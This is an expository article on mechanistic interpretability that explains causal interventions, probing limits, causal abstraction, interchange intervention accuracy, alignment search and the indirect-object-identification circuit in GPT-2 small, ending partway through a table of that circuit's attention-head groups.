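# Causal structure as the standard for understanding what a language model does in a given context

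## What is claimed when researchers say they understand a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what neural networks do by studying the computations inside them. Most of this work now concerns language models, networks that read a stretch of text and score every word or word fragment that could come next. Engineers design how such a network learns, but training sets its numerical weights, often billions of them, and nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. A researcher can inspect every number in a model and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another. Researchers who say they understand what a model is doing therefore need a standard for that claim. Under one proposed causal standard, they understand what the model is doing in a given context when they have a simpler description of it that responds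 to interventions as the model does.

To apply that standard, we first need to know what the researchers claimed. One well-studied case is a small skill in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a text such as "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to", the model tends to continue with "John". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published an analysis claiming, roughly, that on prompts like this the model detects which name has occurred twice, suppresses it, and copies the other one.

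The phrase "prompts like this" specifies the context, which can be narrow or wide. It might mean this one sentence, every sentence with two names, one of which is repeated, or any text where a person's name comes next. Evidence about one of these contexts is weak evidence about the others.

Researchers also have to choose which feature of the output to explain, because GPT-2 small gives a score to each of about 50,000 possible continuations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as a set of prompts plus a single number computed from the output. Here the usual number is the score for "John" minus the score for "Mary".

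That subtraction makes the measurement a comparison between the two names. Anything in the model that raises both names equally cancels out. The measurement therefore excludes whatever makes the model favour a name at all, rather than "the" or "her", and a complete account of why "John" ranked above "Mary" may not explain it. Explanations outside computing work this way too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a broken window when setting out the views of the philosopher Michael Strevens. The fine physical detail of the impact affects exactly how the glass shattered, but most of it is irrelevant to explaining why the glass shattered at all.

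The remaining parts are the description (detect the repeat, suppress it, copy the other name) and the test, which defines what result would count against the description. If the model relies on a signal about which name repeats, replacing that signal with the one from a text where John repeats should push the answer towards "Mary". The choice of replacements also matters. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that a reported score is an average over some population of intervention tests, so two papers can report the same metric but have measured different things.

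### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it.

Two kinds of component add to the stream, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, combines information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the list into a longer one, passes each entry through a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result to the original length. The MLP's neurons are the entries of the longer list. An activation is any number or list of numbers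 that the network computes along the way.

Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream at any layer as a plain sum:

residual stream = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads so far + outputs of all MLPs so far

The embedding is the list of numbers the model starts from for each token. The model turns the final stream into scores for the next token. Transformers are convenient to experiment on because the stream is a sum. A researcher can replace one head's term with another and run the later layers on the result.

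### Causal models and interventions

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of others. Its simplest example is a circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. One gate sets B1 to 1 if A1 and A2 match and to 0 if they differ. Another gate sets B2 in the same way from A3 and A4. The output C is 1 if B1 and B2 match.

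An intervention overrides one of these functions with a fixed value and lets everything downstream run as usual. On the input 0, 1, 0, 0, the circuit has B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, so C = 0. On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, so C is also 0. An interchange intervention runs the circuit on 0, 1, 0, 0 but sets B1 to 1, the value it takes on 1, 1, 1, 0. B1 and B2 now match, so C becomes 1, which neither input produces by itself.

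Outputs alone can't show how the circuit works. It returns 1 exactly when an even number of its inputs are 1. A second circuit, which compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, gives the same output for all sixteen possible inputs. But if we make the matching swap on the second circuit's A1–A3 gate, with the same pair of inputs, its output stays at 0.

In a language model, the variables are activations, and the weights determine the functions that relate them. The most common intervention is ablation, which removes a component's specific contribution. Zero ablation replaces an attention head's output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resampling ablation uses its output on another prompt drawn at random. These methods measure slightly different things. Suppose a head adds the same three points to a model's tendency to refuse on every prompt,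 harmful or harmless. The head appears important under zero ablation, which removes the three points, but appears to have no effect under mean or resampling ablation, which keep them. Both results are correct, because the head raises the overall level of refusal but doesn't contribute to differences between prompts.

An interchange intervention on a network, which many papers call activation patching, also borrows an activation from another input. The difference lies mostly in how researchers pick that input. They usually choose one that differs in a single relevant respect, such as which name repeats, so that a change in the output points to that respect. Barez and colleagues give the basic measurement a simple form. For a component S and a prompt x,

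effect of S on x = (behaviour on the normal run) − (behaviour on the run with S replaced)

and the effect on a behaviour as a whole is the average over the prompts that define it.

### Why answering "what if" counts as explaining

It isn't obvious that results of this kind explain anything. The usual defence draws on the interventionist account of causal explanation that the philosopher James Woodward set out in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Its core appears earlier, in Woodward (1997), where a good explanation shows how an outcome would change if the conditions changed, not only that the outcome was to be expected. It can therefore answer "what if things had been different questions". Geiger and colleagues apply this to computation. On their reading, explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it and answering such questions about it, which also gives some power,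 at least in principle, to control it.

Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser according to a rough formula, height = a × water + b × fertiliser + error. The formula explains the plant's height if it correctly predicts how much taller the plant would have been with somewhat more water, even though it is not a law of nature. It can hold over some range of changes without holding over all of them. The same is true of a claim about GPT-2 that holds for sentences with two names but may fail elsewhere.

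Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, observes that Woodward's early version of the interventionist account lets high-level descriptions count as explanatory but gives no reason to think them better than detailed physical ones. The problem is especially clear for a neural network. With the full list of weights and the code that runs them, researchers can answer every what-if question about the model perfectly, yet nobody thinks that having them amounts to understanding the model. Researchers can use the interventionist account to check whether a simple description is causally right, but it doesn't explain why they should want a simple one, and rival definitions of understanding differ mostly on this point.

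Many philosophers of science would also require more than a correct causal claim before calling something a mechanism. As an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug acts. Experiments on prompts have the same limit. Swapping the names in a prompt is a real intervention, and if the answer changes, it shows that the answer depends on who was named where, but it doesn't show how the model gets from the prompt to the answer.

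### Information that is present but idle

Much interpretability work doesn't intervene on the model. It uses probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. If a probe can predict from layer 12 activations whether a sentence is positive or negative, those activations contain information about sentiment, but the result doesn't establish that the model uses it.

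Information that a probe recovers from a network may have no effect on the network's output. For example, a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative might have a layer that holds just two numbers. The first is 1 when the wording is favourable, and the second is 1 when the review contains an exclamation mark. The label depends only on the first. A probe will recover the exclamation mark from this layer with perfect accuracy, yet changing the second number never changes the label. If positive reviews tend to contain more exclamation marks, the second number will even predict the label.

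Real networks produce the same pattern. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a model picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates. In one setting, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer on 74% of those trials, about 37 times the chance rate. The information had reached the last layer, but the output didn't reflect it. A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than the property it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that instead detects the identity of particular words, which correlates with their category.

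Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used interventions to test the gap between what a probe can decode and what causes a model's answers. They took an existing truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Of the 16 features most aligned with the probe, only 2 were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

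The result is less clear-cut than the title suggests, because the team chose the shared features partly for the answer's sensitivity to them, so some advantage was to be expected. When they ranked features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Both figures are still well above random, and the ordering held across five repetitions. How well a feature lines up with a probe is a weak guide to what the model uses, but this doesn't show that probes find nothing of causal interest.

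Probes can also miss activations that affect a model's output. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching some middle-layer activations changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from them. A null result from ablation also needs careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues point out that if removing some information leaves performance unchanged, the model may hold a second copy or reach the answer by another route.

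### A ladder of claims

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on why interpretability findings so often fail to generalise, sorts claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels the ladder's rungs seeing, doing and imagining. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. The running example in *Position* is refusal, a chat model's tendency to turn down harmful requests.

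The weakest claims are associations. Researchers collect prompts, note which ones the model refused, and check whether an activation h at some layer predicts refusal, that is, whether P(refuse | h) differs from P(refuse). Recordings of ordinary runs are enough to show that refusal can be decoded from that layer. They don't show that the layer produces refusal, because something earlier in the network could be causing both the activation and the refusal.

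To support a claim about an intervention, researchers must overwrite the activation h with a chosen value h′ and compare P(refuse | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary refusal rate, where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposed. A difference shows that intervening at this point changes refusal, on average, for the prompts they tried. It doesn't show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals). Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the two-names task. Suppose a researcher replaces the output of head 9.6, an attention head in GPT-2's layer 9, with its output on a text where the names are swapped. If the answer moves from "John" towards "Mary", the head contributes to the behaviour under that intervention, though other heads may contribute just as much.

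Counterfactual claims concern a single case. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds, someone might ask what change to the model's activations would have made it refuse *that* prompt. An average over many prompts can't answer this. If a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts both before and after an ablation, the ablation may have done nothing, or it may have flipped all 100 answers, 50 in each direction.

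Pearl's procedure for answering counterfactual questions has three steps: infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change the variable of interest, and recompute the outcome with the background conditions held fixed. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) stresses that this requires a fully specified causal model. In medicine the requirement is a serious obstacle, because a patient either took the drug or didn't, and nobody can observe the other outcome. Joshi and colleagues think interpretability has a similar problem. They give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask whether it would have produced "Rome" if its layer-5 activation had been the one from "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching carries out only the second step, so most counterfactual claims in the field are really intervention claims "narrated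 counterfactually".

This seems too strict for raw activations. Unlike a patient, a network can be run again under identical conditions. Its weights and code are a fully specified causal model, so once the prompt and any random draws used in choosing words are fixed, there are no hidden background conditions left to infer. Rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activation in place therefore gives the counterfactual result directly. The paper partly concedes this by allowing that a counterfactual result can hold for one particular run, and it lists as an open question when patching and true counterfactuals coincide in transformers.

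The difficulty returns when the claim is about a concept. "Had the model represented this request as harmful, it would have refused" doesn't specify any activation values, so a researcher has to decide which pattern of activation stands for "harmful", which other activations to hold at their recorded values, and which to let change. Different decisions can give different answers for the same prompt, and rerunning the model can't show which decision was right. Nearly all the claims people care about are of this kind, so the warning applies in most practical cases.

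Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. That figure depends on assigning everyday verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs of the causal ladder. The researchers acknowledge that many authors may use those words loosely, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

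### What "mechanistic" adds

The word "mechanistic" doesn't show which rung researchers are aiming for, because they use it in at least four ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits in image models from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a classification. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic work finds causal mechanisms that link a network's input to its output through its internal representations. In a broader technical sense, it covers any description of a model's internals, including probes. The other two senses are cultural. Some people use the label for work from a particular research community with roots in AI safety, and others use it for interpretability research in general.

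Of the four senses of "mechanistic", only the narrow technical one requires causal evidence, so a paper can be mechanistic in the other three without reporting any interventions. Usage is still unsettled, although Barez and colleagues favour the stricter reading and hold that probing alone does not qualify.

Some researchers would narrow the term further, reserving it for a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding what followed an earlier "A". This well-known finding covers only part of such a path, because someone would still have to explain how the model identifies the text as a repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier "B" leads to a prediction. A full path through a large network could easily be too long for anyone to follow, so any usable account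 has to leave most of it out. To decide what can be left out, Saphra and Wiegreffe look to causal abstraction, the theory of when a coarser causal model is a faithful simplification of a finer one.

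## Causal abstraction, or when a network has the causal structure of an algorithm

A language model is hard to compare with a short description of what it does because the two have different variables. The model has many thousands of activations, while the description may have only two or three quantities, such as which name appears twice. Causal abstraction theory treats both as causal models and defines when interventions on one have the same effects as matching interventions on the other. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the mathematics in full. Geiger, Harding and Icard apply the theory to the older philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation.

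### Exact transformation and constructive abstraction

Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. Comparing them takes two translations. The first, τ (tau), turns a full state of the network, meaning the values of all its variables, into values for the algorithm's variables. The second, ω (omega), turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an *exact transformation* of the network if

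τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left-hand side, a researcher applies i to the network, runs it, and translates the resulting state. On the right-hand side, the researcher translates i first, applies the translated intervention to the algorithm, and runs that. Both routes have to end in the same state.

How strict the equation is depends on which interventions ω covers. If ω covers only choices of input, the equation requires little more than that the network and the algorithm give the same answers. The two earlier circuits would then both satisfy it, even though they pair up their inputs differently. The equation constrains internal structure only when ω also covers interventions on internal variables.

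Exact transformation allows almost any relation between the two sets of variables. *Constructive abstraction* is stricter, because each variable of the algorithm must have its own group of network variables and a rule for reading its value off that group. The groups can't overlap, and the researcher may ignore any network variables left over. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every such alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. They illustrate the last with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked at a target because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Merging the shades into the single value "red" removes a distinction that doesn't affect whether the bird pecks.

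### A network that compares two comparisons

Psychologists use a task called hierarchical equality to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to indicate whether the pairs are alike in one respect, which is whether the two objects in a pair match. The obvious algorithm is the earlier four-input circuit, in which B1 and B2 record whether the first and second pairs match, and the answer is yes (C = 1) if B1 equals B2.

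Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand that carries out this algorithm. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each column in these matrices lists the weights going into one unit:

```
W1 =  1 -1  0  0     W2 =  1 -1  1  0     W3 =  1
     -1  1  0  0           1 -1  1  0           1
      0  0  1 -1          -1  1  0  1          -0.99
      0  0 -1  1          -1  1  0  1          -0.99
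```

After each multiplication, the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Units 1 and 2 of the first hidden layer therefore hold x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, with whichever is negative set to zero. Both are zero if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Units 3 and 4 do the same for the second pair. Write a for the sum of units 1 and 2, and b for the sum of units 3 and 4, so that each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing pair. The remaining layers compute

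output = |a − b| − 0.99 × (a + b), or zero if that is negative

An output of 0 means yes, and a positive output means no. If both pairs match, the output is 0. If both differ, the formula gives −1.98, which becomes 0. If only one pair differs, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The last two weights must be slightly smaller than 1 in magnitude, because weights of exactly −1 would make the output 0 for every input.

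The alignment between the network and the algorithm assigns units 1 and 2 to B1 and units 3 and 4 to B2, and each variable is 1 when its two units are equal. The alignment leaves out the second hidden layer because it has no counterpart in the algorithm. The interchange intervention below runs the network on the input (1, 1, 0, 1) but gives units 3 and 4 the values they have when the input is (0, 0, 1, 1).

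| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 (no) | B1 = 1, B2 = 0, C = 0 (no) |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (yes) | B1 = 1, B2 = 1, C = 1 (yes) |
| First input, with units 3 and 4 from the second | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 (yes) | B1 = 1, B2 set to 1, C = 1 (yes) |

The swap changes the network's answer from no to yes, and setting B2 to 1 does the same in the algorithm. Taking the values of units 3 and 4 from (0, 1, 1, 1) also changes the answer to yes, because both units are zero there too. The network answers no on that input, so the swap doesn't work by copying the second input's answer. The network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs, because the first two values of an input affect the output only through a and the last two only through b.

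The agreement does not extend to every state that a researcher could force on the network. Suppose a researcher sets units 1 and 2 both to 1 while the second pair matches. The two units are equal, so the reading rule would give B1 = 1 and the algorithm would answer yes. But a is now 2, and the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means no. No input puts the network in this state, since x1 can't be both larger and smaller than x2. The theory leaves the translations undefined for such states. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats agreement on the states that inputs produce as a separate, weaker relation called *interchange abstraction*. In practice, researchers can usually check only this relation, which leaves open how the network behaves when someone forces its activations to values they never normally take.

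### Changing the coordinates first

Training rarely produces a network with one tidy group of units for each variable. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show the difficulty with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and reports whether both are 1. Its two hidden units are mixtures of the inputs:

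h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2
h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). The natural algorithm stores the first input in V1 and the second in V2, then checks whether both are true.

Suppose a researcher matches V1 with h1, runs the network on (0, 1), and swaps in the value of h1 from (1, 1), which is 0.60. In the algorithm, V1 and V2 are now both true, so the output is "true". In the network, h1 + h2 is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false". The alignment fails, even though the network gets every ordinary input right.

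The failure comes from the choice of coordinates. The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer holds the two inputs rotated by that angle. If the researcher rotates the hidden values back, swaps the first coordinate, and rotates the result forward again, h1 + h2 is 1.88 and the network correctly outputs "true".

Geiger, Harding and Icard call the general relation *abstraction under translation*. A translation re-expresses the network's state in new variables using a reversible function, so no information is lost. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if some translation within a permitted class of functions makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the re-expressed network.

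If the class of allowed translations is broad, some strange circuits count as implementing the algorithm. One example is another circuit for the equality task, in which D1 records whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. Nothing depends on D1, and no variable records whether the second pair matches. But comparing D1 with D2 reveals whether the second pair matches, and the comparison is reversible, so under this translation the circuit implements the pair-by-pair algorithm. The matching interventions are awkward. Setting B1 to 0 in the algorithm corresponds to fixing D1 at 0 and also rewiring D2 to compute whether the second pair differs.

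Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because someone who knows the translation can control the circuit exactly as the algorithm describes. They doubt that this would explain much. They discuss a theorem showing that, under mild conditions, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it if every reversible function is allowed as a translation. Most work therefore allows only linear changes of coordinates, usually rotations.

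### Interchange intervention accuracy

An exact match is rare in networks trained on realistic tasks, so researchers usually report how often the match holds. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is

IIA = swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output ÷ swaps tried

Each swap needs a base input, which the network is processing, and a source input, which supplies the replacement value. If the two inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

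A network can answer every input correctly and still have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) below 100%. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a small network that decides whether two inputs are both true gets all four input combinations right. There are 16 ordered pairs of these combinations and two variables to swap, which makes 32 tests. The network fails six of them, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

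That score is less impressive than it looks, because many swaps don't change the algorithm's output. Replacing V1 changes the output only when V2 is true and V1 differs between the two inputs, which happens for a quarter of the pairs. A swap that had no effect on the network would therefore pass 24 of the 32 tests and score 75%. On the equality task, it would score 50%. An IIA is hard to interpret without this baseline.

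IIA is also a weaker test than the equation it comes from. An exact transformation requires every variable of the algorithm to have the right value after an intervention, but IIA compares only the final outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the algorithm's variables, mechanisms and causal graph affect the score only through their effect on those outputs.

### Searching for the alignment

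Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which finds one by gradient descent, the same procedure of repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks.

The researcher first chooses an algorithm and one of its variables, such as whether the first pair matches. They then choose a layer to search and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy there. The search can't determine these choices by itself, but the researcher can repeat it with different ones.

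Each training example consists of a base input, a source input, and the output that the algorithm gives for the base when the chosen variable takes its value from the source. On the equality task, the base might be (A, A, B, C) and the source (D, E, F, F). The base answer is no, since only the first pair matches. Taking the value of "first pair matches" from the source changes it to false. Both pairs now count as different, so the target output is yes.

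The search then trains a matrix R, whose k rows are perpendicular directions in the layer's activation space. For each example it replaces the base activation with

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R × h_source − R × h_base)

This formula swaps the part of the activation that lies along the k directions and keeps the rest. The network continues from h_new to an output, and the search adjusts R to bring that output closer to the target. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout. (*Inducing Causal Structure* does the opposite, adjusting the network's weights until it behaves like the algorithm under swaps.)

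Finally, the researcher should measure IIA on pairs that were not used to train R. With 256 directions in a layer of 768 numbers, R has nearly 200,000 entries, so a good score on the training pairs might be partly due to overfitting.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a three-layer feed-forward network they had trained to perfect accuracy on hierarchical equality. In the first layer, the best rotation reached an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm with both equality variables. Matching variables to neurons did much worse, reaching 0.60 in a search over blocks of neighbouring neurons and 0.73 with the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation. These comparisons don't cover every possible grouping of neurons. The scores for the learned rotations are also probably somewhat too high, because they come from the training pairs and each is the best of three runs.

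The score also depended on the layer. The same algorithm scored at most 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third. An ineffective swap would score 0.50. The team also tested an algorithm whose only internal variable is the identity of the first object. This algorithm would solve the task equally well, but it scored no higher than 0.55 in any layer.

Their second experiment shows that even a perfect score can be misleading. They used a version of BERT, an older language model from Google, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The algorithm had one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. In layer 9, a rotation with 256 dimensions per variable reached an IIA of 1.00.

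The team then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for entailment and found that it split almost perfectly into one part for each word. Apparently the model had stored the two words separately at this point and had not yet computed the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps any relation a later layer computes from them, so the original test couldn't distinguish storing the words from storing the relation. The same split failed on the equality network, with scores around 0.51. This strengthens the claim about that network, since its subspace seems to hold the relation and not the objects.

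They also ran the search on networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the equality task. The search couldn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues take this as reassurance that the method doesn't find structure that isn't there in networks of ordinary size. It also means that a high IIA from a very large layer is weak evidence until it is compared with the IIA from an untrained network.

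The method remains in use on much larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to Alpaca, a chat model, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how Meta's Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

### When the match is partial

A post from the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, which might work by adding the first two and then adding the third. To test this hypothesis, we can run the network on 1, 3, 5, which gives 9, and then replace the supposed intermediate sum, 1 + 3 = 4, with the one from the input 4, 5, 6, which is 4 + 5 = 9. If the hypothesis is right, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.

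In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Through layer 4 they could locate each number separately, so no adding had happened yet. By layer 11 they could locate only the total. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers matched better than the hypotheses for other pairs, but none matched fully. They ask what a researcher should conclude if 70% of swaps succeed, since the algorithm might be mostly right or might be a thoroughly misleading account of the network.

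Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues handle such cases with an *approximate* transformation, which adds three choices to the exact one: a measure of how similar two states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the results. IIA measures similarity by whether the outputs agree, and takes the average. An earlier proposal instead uses the largest disagreement over all interventions. That would suit a safety claim better, because a single bad failure could matter more than the average.

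Pîslar and colleagues suggest that a match may be partial because the network does different things on different inputs. Their *combined causal model* divides the inputs into groups and applies a different algorithm to each. For example, a network that adds three numbers might start with the first two when the first number is 3 or less, start with the last two when that number is from 4 to 6, and add all three at once when it is larger.

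One of the available algorithms is trivial. It computes the answer in a single step and specifies nothing in between, so it is always faithful. Assigning every input to it would give a perfect score but explain nothing. The team therefore reports both the IIA and the *strength* of the hypothesis, the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm. A greedy procedure assigns the inputs, using a fixed minimum IIA. It finds the largest group of inputs it can on which some algorithm reaches that minimum, sets those inputs aside, and repeats.

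The results are clearest on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates short logical expressions. When the required IIA was 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. On the addition task, combinations also covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required IIA was 90% or higher, but not when it was 80%.

Some of this gain is automatic, because a combination starts with the inputs that the best single algorithm covers and can only add to them. The procedure also chooses the groups using the same swaps it scores, and the logic task has only 64 possible inputs. A list of which inputs belong to which algorithm is also only a partial explanation until someone can say what the inputs in each group have in common.

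Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address that last problem in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, search for large groups that are almost fully connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. In one test they trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(o1 and o2) or o3". Alignment search found a location in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The swaps worked well among inputs where "o1 and o2" was false, because the location actually held o3, which is the same as the answer on those inputs.

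If o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time, a location that holds only o3 should still pass about 81% of swaps when tested as the final answer. An IIA of 0.78 is therefore what one would expect from mistaking o3 for the final answer, and it does not mean the description is 78% correct.

Larger models gave similar results. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered questions such as who filled a cup. The hypothesis that the model retrieves the name from the statement's position in the list held up well for the first three positions and the last, but failed for those in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, a subspace that was meant to hold the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3% on new examples. Yet swaps among English-speaking cities, or among Spanish-speaking ones, succeeded about 98% of the time. The subspace separated a few major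 languages but didn't represent language in general.

### What a high score allows researchers to claim

An IIA of 95% supports the claim that, for inputs like those sampled, replacing this part of the network with its value from another such input has the effect on the output that the algorithm predicts about 95% of the time. This is a causal claim, which a probe could not support. The score applies to one particular alignment, so a low score may mean only that the search missed a better alignment.

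Each test involves two inputs, and a problem with either can make the test fail, so a score of 95% does not mean that the algorithm describes the network correctly on 95% of inputs. If the description is wrong for one input in ten and every swap involving such an input fails, 19% of swaps will fail. Small errors spread evenly over all inputs could also produce a 19% failure rate, but then the description would not be fully reliable on any group of inputs. Telling these cases apart requires looking at which swaps fail.

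How well a simplified network matches the original also depends on the strength of the interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version, which kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer, agreed with the original 99% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Neither figure is the one true score, and the paper recommends reporting results for several intervention strengths, with confidence intervals. It also warns that a precise estimate of the score doesn't show that the researchers have chosen the right algorithm.

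Geiger, Harding and Icard give a reason not to always prefer a more complicated algorithm that matches a network perfectly. A network might follow the equality algorithm except that one pair of different objects puts it in the state it normally has for matching pairs, and it then gives the wrong answer. An algorithm with that exception written into it would fit exactly. But with the simpler algorithm, a researcher can say that the network got the answer wrong because it *misrepresented* the pair as equal. The exact algorithm doesn't allow this explanation, because the error is part of its procedure.

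## Circuits and the tests they must pass

Circuit research usually starts with a network, whereas alignment search starts with an algorithm and looks for it inside a network. Circuit researchers look for the components that produce a behaviour, then work out what each one does. The resulting subset of components and connections is called a *circuit*. Proposing a circuit is a form of causal abstraction that consists mostly of dropping variables. Researchers can test the proposal by replacing everything outside the circuit with uninformative values. If the circuit produces the behaviour, the behaviour should remain.

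### How GPT-2 small picks between two names

The standard example is the two-names task in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The paper called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. John, whose name appears twice, is the subject.

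The team generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the *logit difference*, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name on 99.3% of the prompts.

They removed heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats in these sentences, so the average carries no information about which name to copy.

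They then traced the behaviour backwards from the output with a method they called *path patching*. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, so it can't distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that acts only through other heads. Path patching changes the output only along chosen routes. Patching the direct route to the final scores identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the main contributors to the right name. They next looked for the heads that determine where these three attend, and kept working back towards the input. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

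| Group | Heads | Role on the Mary and John prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Supply the same signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
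| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

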